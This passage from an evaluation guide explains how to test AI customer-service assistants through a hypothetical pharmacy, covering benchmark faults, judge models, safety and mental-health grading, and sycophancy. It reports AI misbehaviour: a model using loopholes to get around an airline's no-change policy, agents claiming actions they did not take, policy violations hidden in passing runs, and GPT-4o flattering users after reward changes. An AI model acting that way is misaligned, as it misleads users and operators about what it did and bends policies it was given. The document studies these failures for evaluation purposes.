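An assistant may also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5 four times on each of τ-bench's shop tasks. It succeeded in 79% of runs, which is the best estimate of the share of customers it would serve successfully, since each customer gets one attempt. It completed 92% of the tasks at least once but only 58% all four times. About a third of the tasks were therefore completed in some runs but not others, and a developer might start with those tasks.

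### When the check is wrong

Suppose the pharmacy's policy allows a refund either to the card or as account credit, but the developer has recorded only the card refund as correct. The customer says either is fine, the assistant issues credit, and the program marks a valid solution as a failure. The developer can prevent this by accepting both final states or by giving the simulated customer a preference.

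Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) reviewed every τ-bench task for *SABER* and found many such faults. One airline task accepted a booking with no checked bags but rejected the same booking with three free bags, although the policy allowed both. In another task, the expected answer broke the policy by compensating a passenger for a delay when the passenger did not want to change or cancel the flight, so an assistant that followed the policy would fail. They estimate that faults like these limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks.

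The faults also distorted comparisons between models. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 came last of three models with 45.3%, behind Claude Sonnet 4 (51.3%) and Qwen3-Thinking (49.3%). On the corrected tasks, it came first with 78.9%, ahead of Claude (72.1%) and Qwen (58.5%). The researchers had also given the simulated customers fuller instructions, which probably explains part of the rise in scores. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that faulty and ambiguous airline tasks understated by nearly 50% how consistently leading agents succeed. They argue that nobody can interpret a pass rate without examining the logs behind it.

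It is less clear whether the check was wrong to fail Claude Opus 4.5 on a flight-booking task. The airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy tickets. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes the developer's account of two loopholes the model found. It could cancel the ticket and book a new one, or upgrade the ticket to a class that allowed changes and then change it. The expected answer was a refusal, so the model lost marks. It stopped using the loopholes when the policy stated that the aim was to prevent any route to a change. The passenger would probably call the original solution valid, and the airline would probably disagree. If the pharmacy's assistant finds a similar loophole, the pharmacy should clarify its policy before deciding whether to count the result as a failure.

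Outcome checks can also pass an assistant that has done nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that ended every conversation immediately would pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks. In many of these tasks the correct response is to refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged. If some of the pharmacy's simulated customers aren't entitled to a refund, an assistant that crashes at the first message will pass those tests. To catch this, the pharmacy can require the assistant to look up the order and have a judge model check that it explained the refusal correctly.

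Two trial runs would reveal many of these faults before the pharmacy relies on its tests. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task to prove that the task can be solved, and considers a task probably broken if a leading model never passes it. The pharmacy can also run an assistant that does nothing, which should fail every task.

### Rules on the way to the right result

If the assistant refunds £6.40 without confirming the customer's identity, the final database may still match the intended one. Cao and colleagues measured how often successes on τ-bench hide such violations. They gave a GPT-5 judge the policy, the correct answer to the task and the whole transcript, including tool calls. A run counted as a clean success only if the assistant:

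- followed the policy;
- described the policy correctly;
- did what it claimed to have done;
- reported data accurately;
- respected the customer's wishes; and
- answered the customer's questions.

| Model | Shop tasks: all successes | Shop tasks: clean successes | Airline tasks: all successes | Airline tasks: clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
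| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes contained at least one rule violation, depending on the model and the type of task. Mistral did better than Kimi on the shop tasks when only the outcome counted, but worse when following the rules also counted. All three models had perfect scores for tone, so a judge that checked only politeness would have missed the violations.

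The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with about 94% of its rejections. They did not do the same for the successes it had accepted, so the judge may have missed other violations. The six checks also give the same weight to a misquoted baggage rule and an unauthorised refund. The pharmacy should count the two kinds of fault separately, because it might release an assistant with the first but not the second.

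A program can enforce some rules before the assistant acts. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes tools that carry out any correctly written request, even one the policy forbids. It reports that agents completed significantly more tasks when a program checked the rules first. The pharmacy could set its refund tool to run only when the log shows a successful identity check and the order is eligible.

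Only a few steps need this protection. In the runs that Cuadron and colleagues analysed, 14–18% of steps changed the database. Extra or missing changes greatly reduced the odds of success, while extra or missing look-ups had little effect. This is partly because the program scores a run by comparing the database, which only those steps can alter. Rules about what the assistant says, such as not inventing a deadline for returns, still need a judge.

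### Satisfied customers whose task failed

Some companies use simulated customers and a judge model as a release gate, a test that a new version must pass before it reaches users. The simulated customers talk to the old and new versions, the judge model scores the conversations, and the version with the higher score goes live. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study at Amazon, tested whether this procedure selects the version that completes more tasks.

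The researchers ran 25 agent configurations, based on models from six companies, on shop and airline tasks from τ²-bench and collected about 3,700 transcripts. Outcome checks determined which tasks succeeded. On the shop tasks, a model also checked some statements, but this rarely changed the result. Four models then judged the transcripts as an operations supervisor would, with access to the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls. In a separate test, a judge played an ordinary shopper who saw only the visible messages and rated how the conversation felt.

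Three people also rated 150 conversations from the visible messages, without knowing which agent had written them or whether the task had succeeded. They were satisfied with 40 conversations, giving them at least 5 out of 7. Of those 40, 23 had failed (57.5%), almost the same rate as in the full set, where 86 of 150 had failed (57.3%). The panel's satisfaction therefore could not be used to tell whether the customer had got what they asked for.

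With only 40 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the 57.5% runs from about 42% to 71%, so a modest relationship between satisfaction and success is still possible. But across all 150 conversations, higher satisfaction was not associated with more success (the correlation was −0.15). Ratings of respect, clarity and helpfulness did not predict success any better.

The panel was told to rate the feeling of being served and couldn't see the database, so it wasn't necessarily careless. In one conversation, a customer asked to change all their pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, V-neck shirt. The agent said it had made both changes, but one order remained unchanged. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, and even the supervisor judge, which could see the tool calls, gave it 7.

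Overall, though, the supervisor judge did better. Of the conversations it approved, 20.0% had failed, about half the base rate of 40.2%. That result isn't directly comparable with the panel's because the two graded different conversations. The panel rated conversations with a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 12 configurations, four of which the researchers had deliberately impaired. The table compares the graders on each set of conversations, with Claude Opus 4.8 as both judges.

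| Grader | What it saw | Conversations | Failures among those it approved | Failures in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | Visible messages | 150 | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Shopper judge | Visible messages | The same 150 | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| Supervisor judge | Goal, tool calls and messages | The same 150 | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| Shopper judge | Visible messages | About 3,700 | 32.7% | 40.2% |
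| Supervisor judge | Goal, tool calls and messages | About 3,700 | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The supervisor judge was more useful than the shopper judge on both sets, but its advantage over the human panel was much smaller than the 20.0% suggests. Some of the recorded failures could be valid solutions, because τ²-bench inherited the faulty airline and shop tasks, which its developers corrected only later.

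The study had only three raters and used synthetic tasks with no live customers. The lack of live customers matters for the satisfaction result, because a real customer eventually notices that a refund hasn't arrived. A survey sent a week after the chat might therefore reveal missing refunds that a rating at the end of it does not.

The pharmacy still needs to know how customers feel. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), 43.8% of 4,594 conversations that passed the task check left at least one of the user's needs partly or wholly unmet. For example, a customer who doubts their own memory may want the assistant to check a fact against the order record, but the assistant can process the request without doing so. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend measuring both satisfaction and task completion.

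### Choosing between two versions

Despite its mistakes on individual conversations, the supervisor judge ranked the agents well. Its average scores put the 25 configurations in nearly the same order as the outcome checks, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means an identical order). The ranking was fairly easy because success rates varied widely, from 28% to 87%. When two configurations differed by at least 10 percentage points, the judge ranked the worse one higher in only 0.9% of pairs. When they differed by less, it did so in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31%, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

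Most release decisions are of the second kind. The pharmacy is more likely to compare its assistant with the same assistant after a small change to the instructions than with a much weaker model. If it made ten such choices with this judge, it should expect to choose the worse version about three times. Each mistake would lower the success rate by less than 10 percentage points, but even a 5-point drop would mean 100 more failed refunds in a month with 2,000 requests.

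The 31% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.6–50%. The outcome checks can't reliably rank such close pairs either. Most configurations' success rates had a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points, so if two differ by 2 points, the one that scored lower may be better. The 31% figure is therefore more useful as a warning that the gate can't separate similar versions than as a precise error rate.

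A panel of all four judges was also wrong on 31% of close pairs. Letting the judge decline to choose when the gap between two scores was within the sampling noise cut the error rate to 14.8%, but the judge then ranked only 31–49% of the close pairs. When the judge declines, the pharmacy can keep the old version, choose the cheaper one, or run more tasks with outcome checks.

A judge's preference for its own model family matters more when a version has to reach a fixed score than when agents are only ranked. On a seven-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scored agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the others. The comparison can't show how much of that difference comes from Opus favouring Claude agents and how much from GPT-5.5 marking them down. The two judges ranked the agents similarly, but if the pharmacy required an average of 5 out of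 7, that difference could decide whether a version went live. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a judge from a different model family.

### Cheap signals and failed repairs

The researchers also tested a free signal, whether a conversation reached a normal end. On the 12 Claude configurations, it tracked success slightly better than the supervisor judge, which cost about $0.60 per release decision. The correlations were 0.87 for the signal and 0.80 for the judge. But the researchers had deliberately impaired four of the configurations by limiting their output or number of steps, or by ending the conversation at the first error, and the signal detects exactly these kinds of faults. In the main test, only 3.5% of the 1,485 failed conversations ended early. The rest reached a normal end with the task undone or done wrongly.

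The pharmacy should still check the signal for every new version, because it is free and would reveal a badly set output limit. Satisfaction ratings may miss even that error. One of the 12 configurations stopped after six steps and never completed a task, yet the panel gave it an average rating of 4.64 out of 7, the second highest.

Varying the simulated customers made the test harder. The researchers wrote six personas: cooperative, impatient, distracted, anxious, terse and sceptical. On the shop tasks, the average success rate of the 12 configurations fell from 47% with the standard simulated customer to 27% with the personas, but their ranking stayed much the same. Testing with only one cooperative customer clearly missed many failures, though these results don't show whether the personas resemble real customers.

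The personas also affected satisfaction independently of task success. Agents completed 38% of tasks for both anxious and sceptical customers, but the shopper judge's ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points. The pharmacy's satisfaction score could therefore fall one month simply because more of the customers who wrote in were sceptical.

Attempts to correct the judge's scores failed. When Bodhwani and colleagues weighted the personas to match the human ratings, the correlation with success rose from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to set the weights. On personas they had left out, it fell to 0.68, worse than with no correction.

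They therefore propose calibrating the gate from time to time instead of trying to repair it. A team runs the judge and the outcome checks on the same representative tasks to find how far apart two candidates' judge scores must be to reliably predict a difference in success. For routine changes, it can then use the judge alone when the gap is at least that large. The team repeats the calibration when the judge, the simulated users or the range of candidate versions changes, or when two candidates are nearly equal, rather than on fixed dates.

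This routine would save the pharmacy little on refunds. Using the judge also requires simulated conversations, so once the pharmacy has written down the intended final states, checking the database is cheaper and more accurate. The judge is more useful for failures that the database doesn't record, such as a confusing explanation of the refund. But its calibration on refunds doesn't show how well it detects those failures, so the pharmacy would have to test that separately.

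## Harmful replies, users in distress and flattery

The pharmacy can check a refund against its database and a dose against a leaflet. It has no similar reference for deciding whether a reply helped someone do harm, whether it was safe for a suicidal customer, or whether the assistant was just telling a customer what they wanted to hear. Competent people disagree about all three. Flattery and failures with distressed customers are also hard to spot because they can build up over many messages that each look fine.

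### Harmful replies

Suppose a customer asks how to get sleeping tablets without a prescription. The assistant says this is unsafe and it can't recommend it, then mentions that some foreign websites don't ask for a prescription. One reviewer might fail the reply because it helps the customer, and another might pass it because it mostly discourages them. Both reviewers have all the evidence they need, as a judge model would, so their disagreement is about the standard for failing a reply.

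Many developers use safety judges, models trained to label replies as harmful or safe. Their makers generally report high agreement with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges under harder conditions, on replies that testers had tried to make harmful. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four openly available models in several ways. People graded 6,642 replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or above counted as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. One judge's accuracy on replies to plain requests was about 45% for one model and 58% for another, so a safety judge that works for one assistant may not work for its successor.

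Judges would probably do better than this on ordinary conversations. Most attempts ended in obvious refusals, so people graded only replies that another judge had already flagged, which removed the easy cases. The four judges are also old and specialised. The graders counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, so a judge that looks for usable instructions would be scored as wrong on those replies.

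The results do show that false alarms can be common. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages, but most replies had low grades, which fits the counts.) False alarms matter most in tests that generate many replies to each request and count the request as a failure if the judge flags any of them. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% will flag at least one of a hundred acceptable replies 63% of the time. In one comparison, the method that had seemed best at provoking harmful replies came last once the researchers corrected for false alarms. The pharmacy could make a similar mistake if it generated more replies from its new version than from its old one.

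Adding more safety judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests the four judges were nearly unanimous but wrong. Three of them were 51–59% accurate overall but only 17–30% accurate on replies that all the other judges got wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest for the judges raised average accuracy to 70%, but the pharmacy can't ignore a kind of harm just because it is hard for its judge to assess.

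Judges also differ in which harms they notice. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three safety judges flagged similar shares of replies, between 14% and 20%, but each was more sensitive to some kinds of harm than to others. Pairwise kappas ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that judges without a reference answer recognised overt harm such as violence more reliably than unsafe financial advice. The pharmacy's harmful replies will probably look more like the financial advice, with a professional tone and no alarming words.

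Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the language and style of a reply can affect how consistent the verdicts are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which an apology at the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. The pharmacy can test its own judge by adding an apology or a disclaimer to replies that its pharmacists have failed, without changing the help the replies give. The judge's verdicts should stay the same.

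The test set also needs legitimate requests. A parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets may ask how many are dangerous, and an assistant that refuses to discuss overdoses fails that parent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how safely the model handles harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

For these failures, the evidence favours using a judge to find suspicious replies and people to decide on them. The pharmacy first writes down what counts as a failure, with borderline examples such as the reply about foreign websites. It sets a low threshold for the judge to flag a reply, and a pharmacist confirms each flag before it counts against a version. Pharmacists also need to read some unflagged replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cannot show how many harmful replies a judge misses, because nobody in the study graded the unflagged ones. Simulated users are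 useful for playing customers who rephrase a refused request or return to it later.

### How a conversation with a distressed customer goes wrong

An evaluator who reads only the last exchange of a conversation can miss signs that a user is in distress. For example, a customer asks a pharmacy's AI assistant to cancel their repeat prescription and mentions that they haven't been sleeping. A few messages later, they cancel all their other orders. The assistant offers to pause the orders instead, and the customer writes, "no, I won't be needing any of it". That exchange looks like a politely handled cancellation on its own, but an evaluator who reads the whole conversation will ask why the assistant never checked whether the customer was safe.

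OpenAI now tests its models on conversations about self-harm in which the danger typically isn't clear from any single message. Warning signs may also be spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety information from one conversation to the next for a limited time. If the pharmacy's assistant used such notes, an evaluator would need to see them too.

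The assistant's replies can also make matters worse. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks a chatbot for reassurance about contamination. The chatbot provides it, and the person feels better for a while, then asks again. The reassurance helps to keep the compulsion going, but a one-turn test would pass each reply.

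To measure such effects, the researchers simulated 30 users, each combining one of five psychological vulnerabilities with one of six aims, such as seeking permission for something risky. Nine chatbots each talked to every user three times, for up to ten turns, and a judge model scored every turn. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with simulated mania and psychosis. Newer chatbots were generally safer, except those in the Grok family. Some of the increase may come from the simulated users, which were designed to probe for failures. The judge separated conversations of known high and low risk almost perfectly, but that is weak evidence of how well it scores borderline ones.

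*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of rising emotion more directly. The study simulated 298 scenarios, most of them morally difficult, in two versions with each of five chatbots. In one version the user had a consistent character, and in the other the user also became angrier in stages, challenged the chatbot and finally withdrew. A model labelled all 2,980 conversations for breakdowns, such as repeating the same refusal, offering empty sympathy or agreeing that a wrong didn't matter.

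With escalation, the share of conversations with at least one breakdown rose from 64% to 77% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 91% for Llama 3 8B. The other three chatbots were already above 90%. Conversations on harmless subjects had the largest rise of any scenario type, 8.9 percentage points, so a team that tests only alarming openings could miss many failures.

The definition of a breakdown is broad and the chatbots are old, so the change is more informative than the rates. The check on the labels was also weak, because the three people who approved 92% of a sample of 100 were reviewing the model's labels rather than writing their own. In a separate check, people graded 70 conversations independently. Their average scores correlated with a GPT-4o judge's at 0.65 for empathy but only 0.34 for ethical guidance, so the judge was better at recognising a sympathetic tone than at assessing advice.

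### Four judges and the experts

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of judge models and experts on mental-health replies, found a similar pattern. The paper introduced MentalAlign-70k, a dataset of 1,000 one-turn conversations, each with one human reply and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four judge models scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

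The researchers measured consistency with an intraclass correlation. A value of 1 means a judge and the experts separate good chatbots from bad ones in the same way, even if the judge always gives higher scores. Overrating is the judge's average score minus the experts'.

| Quality | Consistency with experts, range over four judges | Overrating, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85–0.95 | 0.25 to 0.77 |
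| Informativeness | 0.86–0.92 | −0.14 to 0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84–0.91 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73–0.90 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36–0.87 | 0.03 to 0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31–0.73 | 0.05 to 0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26–0.69 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

Badawi and colleagues sensibly conclude that safety still needs human oversight, but the low reliability figures for safety don't prove that the judges can't recognise a dangerous reply. The experts gave all nine models an average between 4.46 and 4.96 for safety, so the judges had little difference to detect. Zhu described the same problem with other reliability figures. The estimates are also very uncertain. For GPT-4o's safety scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.86.

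The high figures need caution too, because the researchers averaged each model's scores over all 1,000 conversations before comparing judges with experts. A judge can rank nine chatbots correctly on average and still pass a reply that puts a customer in danger. The experts also worked quickly, taking 5–10 minutes for ten replies with seven scores each, or roughly 4–9 seconds per score.

### When clinicians agree

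A test called VERA-MH has produced better agreement on the narrower question of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. Three clinicians graded each one on whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user towards human help, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI system. A form with 30 specific items determined the grades. For example, a chatbot that never asked an at-risk user about suicidal thoughts or current safety received the worst grade, "high potential for harm", for how it asked about risk.

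Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among clinicians and 0.81 between their majority verdict and GPT-4o, which acted as the judge. This doesn't mean that the judge was better than a clinician, because a majority verdict evens out individual errors. When the researchers treated GPT-4o as one more rater, alpha was 0.76. Three other judges reached 0.77–0.82 with the majority. But depending on the judge, GPT-4o and the others gave a milder grade in 15–23% of the cases that the clinicians had graded "high potential for harm".

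The form probably explains much of this success. Judges are poor at noticing omissions, such as a failure to ask about suicide, unless they have a specific question to answer. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reported relatively low agreement in an earlier trial with 15 clinicians. *VERA-MH* (2026) attributes part of the later improvement to narrower questions and a fixed order for answering them.

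In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists trained on shared criteria graded 360 mental-health replies on eight qualities. They agreed poorly, with intraclass correlations of only 0.09–0.30, and disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they had different ideas of good care, including how directive a chatbot should be.

Specific questions may account for much of the difference between the two studies, but VERA-MH's clinicians also had more in common. All worked for Spring Health, the company that created the test, and they received feedback on their agreement as they worked. Their agreement shows that trained colleagues can apply one standard consistently, but not that other clinicians would choose that standard. Even among these colleagues, 27.5% of disagreements involved one clinician seeing best practice where another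 saw a high potential for harm.

The simulated users were less successful. Clinicians' ratings of how openly a user disclosed their distress matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time, and the clinicians found the users' communication style only somewhat realistic. This matters because customers who only hint at suicide are the hardest to recognise. If the pharmacy writes a brief for such a customer, a clinician should read some of the conversations to check that the simulated customer didn't state the danger outright.

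Raw agreement can be misleading here too. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge and two human annotators agreed on 78–87% of 100 simulated counselling conversations, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39.

### OpenAI's figures and the problem of rare cases

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 replies in serious mental-health situations and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If they rejected similar shares of replies, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was at most about 0.42–0.54.

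The clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In an automated test of similar conversations, 91% of the updated model's replies passed, compared with 77% for the earlier GPT-5. Both results show an improvement, but against different older models, so the clinicians' result doesn't confirm the size of the improvement in the automated test.

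Results from difficult test cases can also conflict with results from live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the next model's score on difficult mental-health conversations fell from 0.944 to 0.883, while early measurements with real users suggested a slight improvement. The test used very long conversations that already contained bad replies from past models. The trial with real users included ordinary conversations but was too small to measure such rare failures precisely.

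In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe replies had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. It gave no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%. OpenAI reported further gains for GPT-6 Astra in September.

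Live failures are hard to find because they are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, 100,000 messages to the pharmacy would include 50. A judge with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would find 45 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Clinicians would read about 23 flagged messages for every real one, which is tedious but far better than 2,000 if they read at random. The pharmacy should therefore evaluate the screen mainly by its recall.

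In the best-supported approach to these failures, clinicians first turn the pharmacy's protocol into specific questions, such as whether the assistant asked directly about suicide and whether it offered a crisis service that was open at the time. A judge model reads the whole conversation and answers these questions. The test conversations come from clinicians, simulated users and past incidents, and some run for many turns. Clinicians then review the serious failures and a sample of the passes, working in short shifts to limit the effect on them. If they disagree about what the assistant should have done, the pharmacy's clinical lead has to settle the protocol before the judge's score is meaningful.

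### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users or tell them what they wanted to hear. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed OpenAI's review.

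OpenAI tested the update on prepared questions, and the results, including those on behaviour, generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it.

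Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone, but nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good results from its tests and user trial. It released the update, and later called that "the wrong call".

The user trial was probably a weak test, because the update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval. Zhou's experiment with mathematics problems had the same flaw, except that the model learned to get high ratings from a judge model instead of from users.

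By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised several changes:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good.
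- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Conversations with expert testers count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.

The company wrote this account itself, within a week and without figures, and calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It also doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If that happened regularly, ignoring their concerns was more understandable, and blocking every release that feels slightly off would delay many good ones. The pharmacy can measure how often its own testers raise false alarms by recording each tester's concerns before a release and checking later which were justified.

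A vague concern can also lead to a quick test. If a pharmacist says the new version feels too eager to please, the team can ask which passages gave that impression and write 50 conversations in which customers hold mistaken beliefs. Running these conversations on both versions might delay the release by a day or two.

### Testing flattery over several turns

A test with one question and one answer can only catch flattery in the first reply. Suppose an assistant correctly says that antibiotics don't cure colds, and has a 5% chance of giving way each time the user objects. A test with one objection finds the failure in 5% of conversations, while a test with five finds it in 23%. If the assistant becomes more likely to give way as the conversation goes on, the gap will be larger.

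Recent tests therefore follow flattery through a conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues scored excessive agreement, among other risks, at every turn, and found that reducing one kind of risk could make another worse. Deng and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a user plays down the harm they have done and the chatbot agrees to keep the conversation friendly. One user argued that a single vase didn't matter because shops are rich. The chatbot replied that it might not matter much, but told the user to act responsibly anyway.

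A judge for flattery also has to distinguish it from kindness. *FIGS* (2026), a test of flattery over several turns, aims to do this with two judging passes, one for an overall score and one for separate rules drawn from social psychology. The pharmacy's judge needs to make the same distinction. "That sounds miserable, and I can see why you want something stronger" is sympathetic. It becomes flattery only if the assistant then agrees that the customer needs antibiotics. A judge told to penalise warmth would give higher scores to an assistant that is correct but cold.

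The judge therefore needs the correct fact and the whole conversation. It can record whether the assistant's first answer was right, whether that answer later changed, and what the customer said just before the change. A change is reasonable if the customer supplies new information, such as a doctor's diagnosis of a bacterial infection. The test should include some customers who do this.

Flattery can also be present from the first reply. To find it, the pharmacy can run each conversation twice, once with a simulated customer who believes antibiotics cure colds and once with one who doubts it. The assistant may change its tone but should give both customers the same facts. Someone has to check that the simulated customer keeps to the assigned belief, because the simulator Huang tested often failed to do so.

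The evidence favours simulated customers who persist, a judge model that is given the facts, and unscripted conversations with expert testers before each release. The testers look for changes in behaviour that no existing test covers. Customer ratings still help find confusing or rude replies, but a rise in ratings after an update is no evidence that flattery hasn't increased.

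## Combining judge verdicts with a small number of human ones

For most of these failures, the pharmacy will have thousands of verdicts from a judge model and a few hundred from people. The judge's verdicts are cheap but biased, and the human ones are usually too few to give a precise failure rate. Statistical methods can combine the two, and how much money this saves depends mainly on how well the judge's verdicts match the human ones and how common the failure is.

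### Correcting the judge's failure rate

The judge described earlier catches 70% of missing warnings and flags 5.6% of acceptable conversations. Its flags therefore include some false alarms and leave out some failures:

flag rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If the judge flags 20% of a month's conversations, the true rate is (0.20 − 0.056) / (0.70 − 0.056), or about 22.4%. In 1,000 conversations, that means 224 missing warnings. The judge catches 157 of them and raises 43 false alarms, for a total of 200 flags.

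The formula comes from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models and shows that a judge's raw rate can be too high or too low. The pharmacy's judge overstates the problem when fewer than about 16% of conversations lack a warning, and understates it when more do. The judge also makes changes look smaller than they are. If its flag rate falls from 20% to 12%, the true rate has fallen from 22.4% to 10%.

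The pharmacy knows its judge's recall and false-alarm rate only from a limited number of human verdicts, so the margin of error has to include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance, rewritten for failure rates, is

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + T²R(1 − R)/a + (1 − T)²A(1 − A)/b] / (R − A)²

Here *F* is the flag rate among *n* judged conversations, *T* is the corrected failure rate, *R* is the judge's recall measured on *a* known failures, and *A* is its false-alarm rate measured on *b* acceptable conversations.

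Suppose the judge grades 10,000 conversations in the month. If the pharmacy treats recall and the false-alarm rate as exact, its estimate is 22.4%, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. But it measured those rates on 100 failures and 900 acceptable conversations, and including the sampling uncertainty in them widens the margin to 3.8 points. With only 50 of each, the margin would be 8.9 points. Having the judge grade another 10,000 conversations would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human verdicts.

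In simulations by Lee and colleagues, 95% intervals based on the judge's raw rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

### When the error rates don't carry over

The formula works when failures become more or less common, as long as the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, which they may not. Suppose a new version of the assistant omits warnings just as often as the old one but writes more smoothly, and the judge now catches only 50% of the omissions instead of 70%. The flag rate falls from 20% to 15.5%. With the old recall, the formula estimates a true rate of about 15.5%, down from 22.4%, although the assistant hasn't improved.

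Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case that was worse. Two judges graded Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. One judge, Mistral Large, had a net detection rate of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates more than doubled the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

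Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's net detection rate separately for each model and reporting the difference with its interval. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing one correction across models, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still found a gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

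Judge error rates measured on other material can be just as misleading. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used judge models to estimate what share of the labels in part of an image benchmark were wrong. The corrected estimate ranged from 42% to 87%, depending on which other image sets were used to measure the judges' error rates. It was 48% when the error rates were measured against human labels for the benchmark itself.

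The same problem arises between groups of customers. If the judge misses more failures when customers write in a second language, a correction based on the pharmacy's overall error rates will understate the failure rate for those customers. It will also give the wrong overall failure rate if the share of such customers changes.

### Having people grade a random sample

The pharmacy can avoid relying on old error rates by having pharmacists grade a random sample of the same month's conversations. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines that sample with the judge's verdicts on all the conversations:

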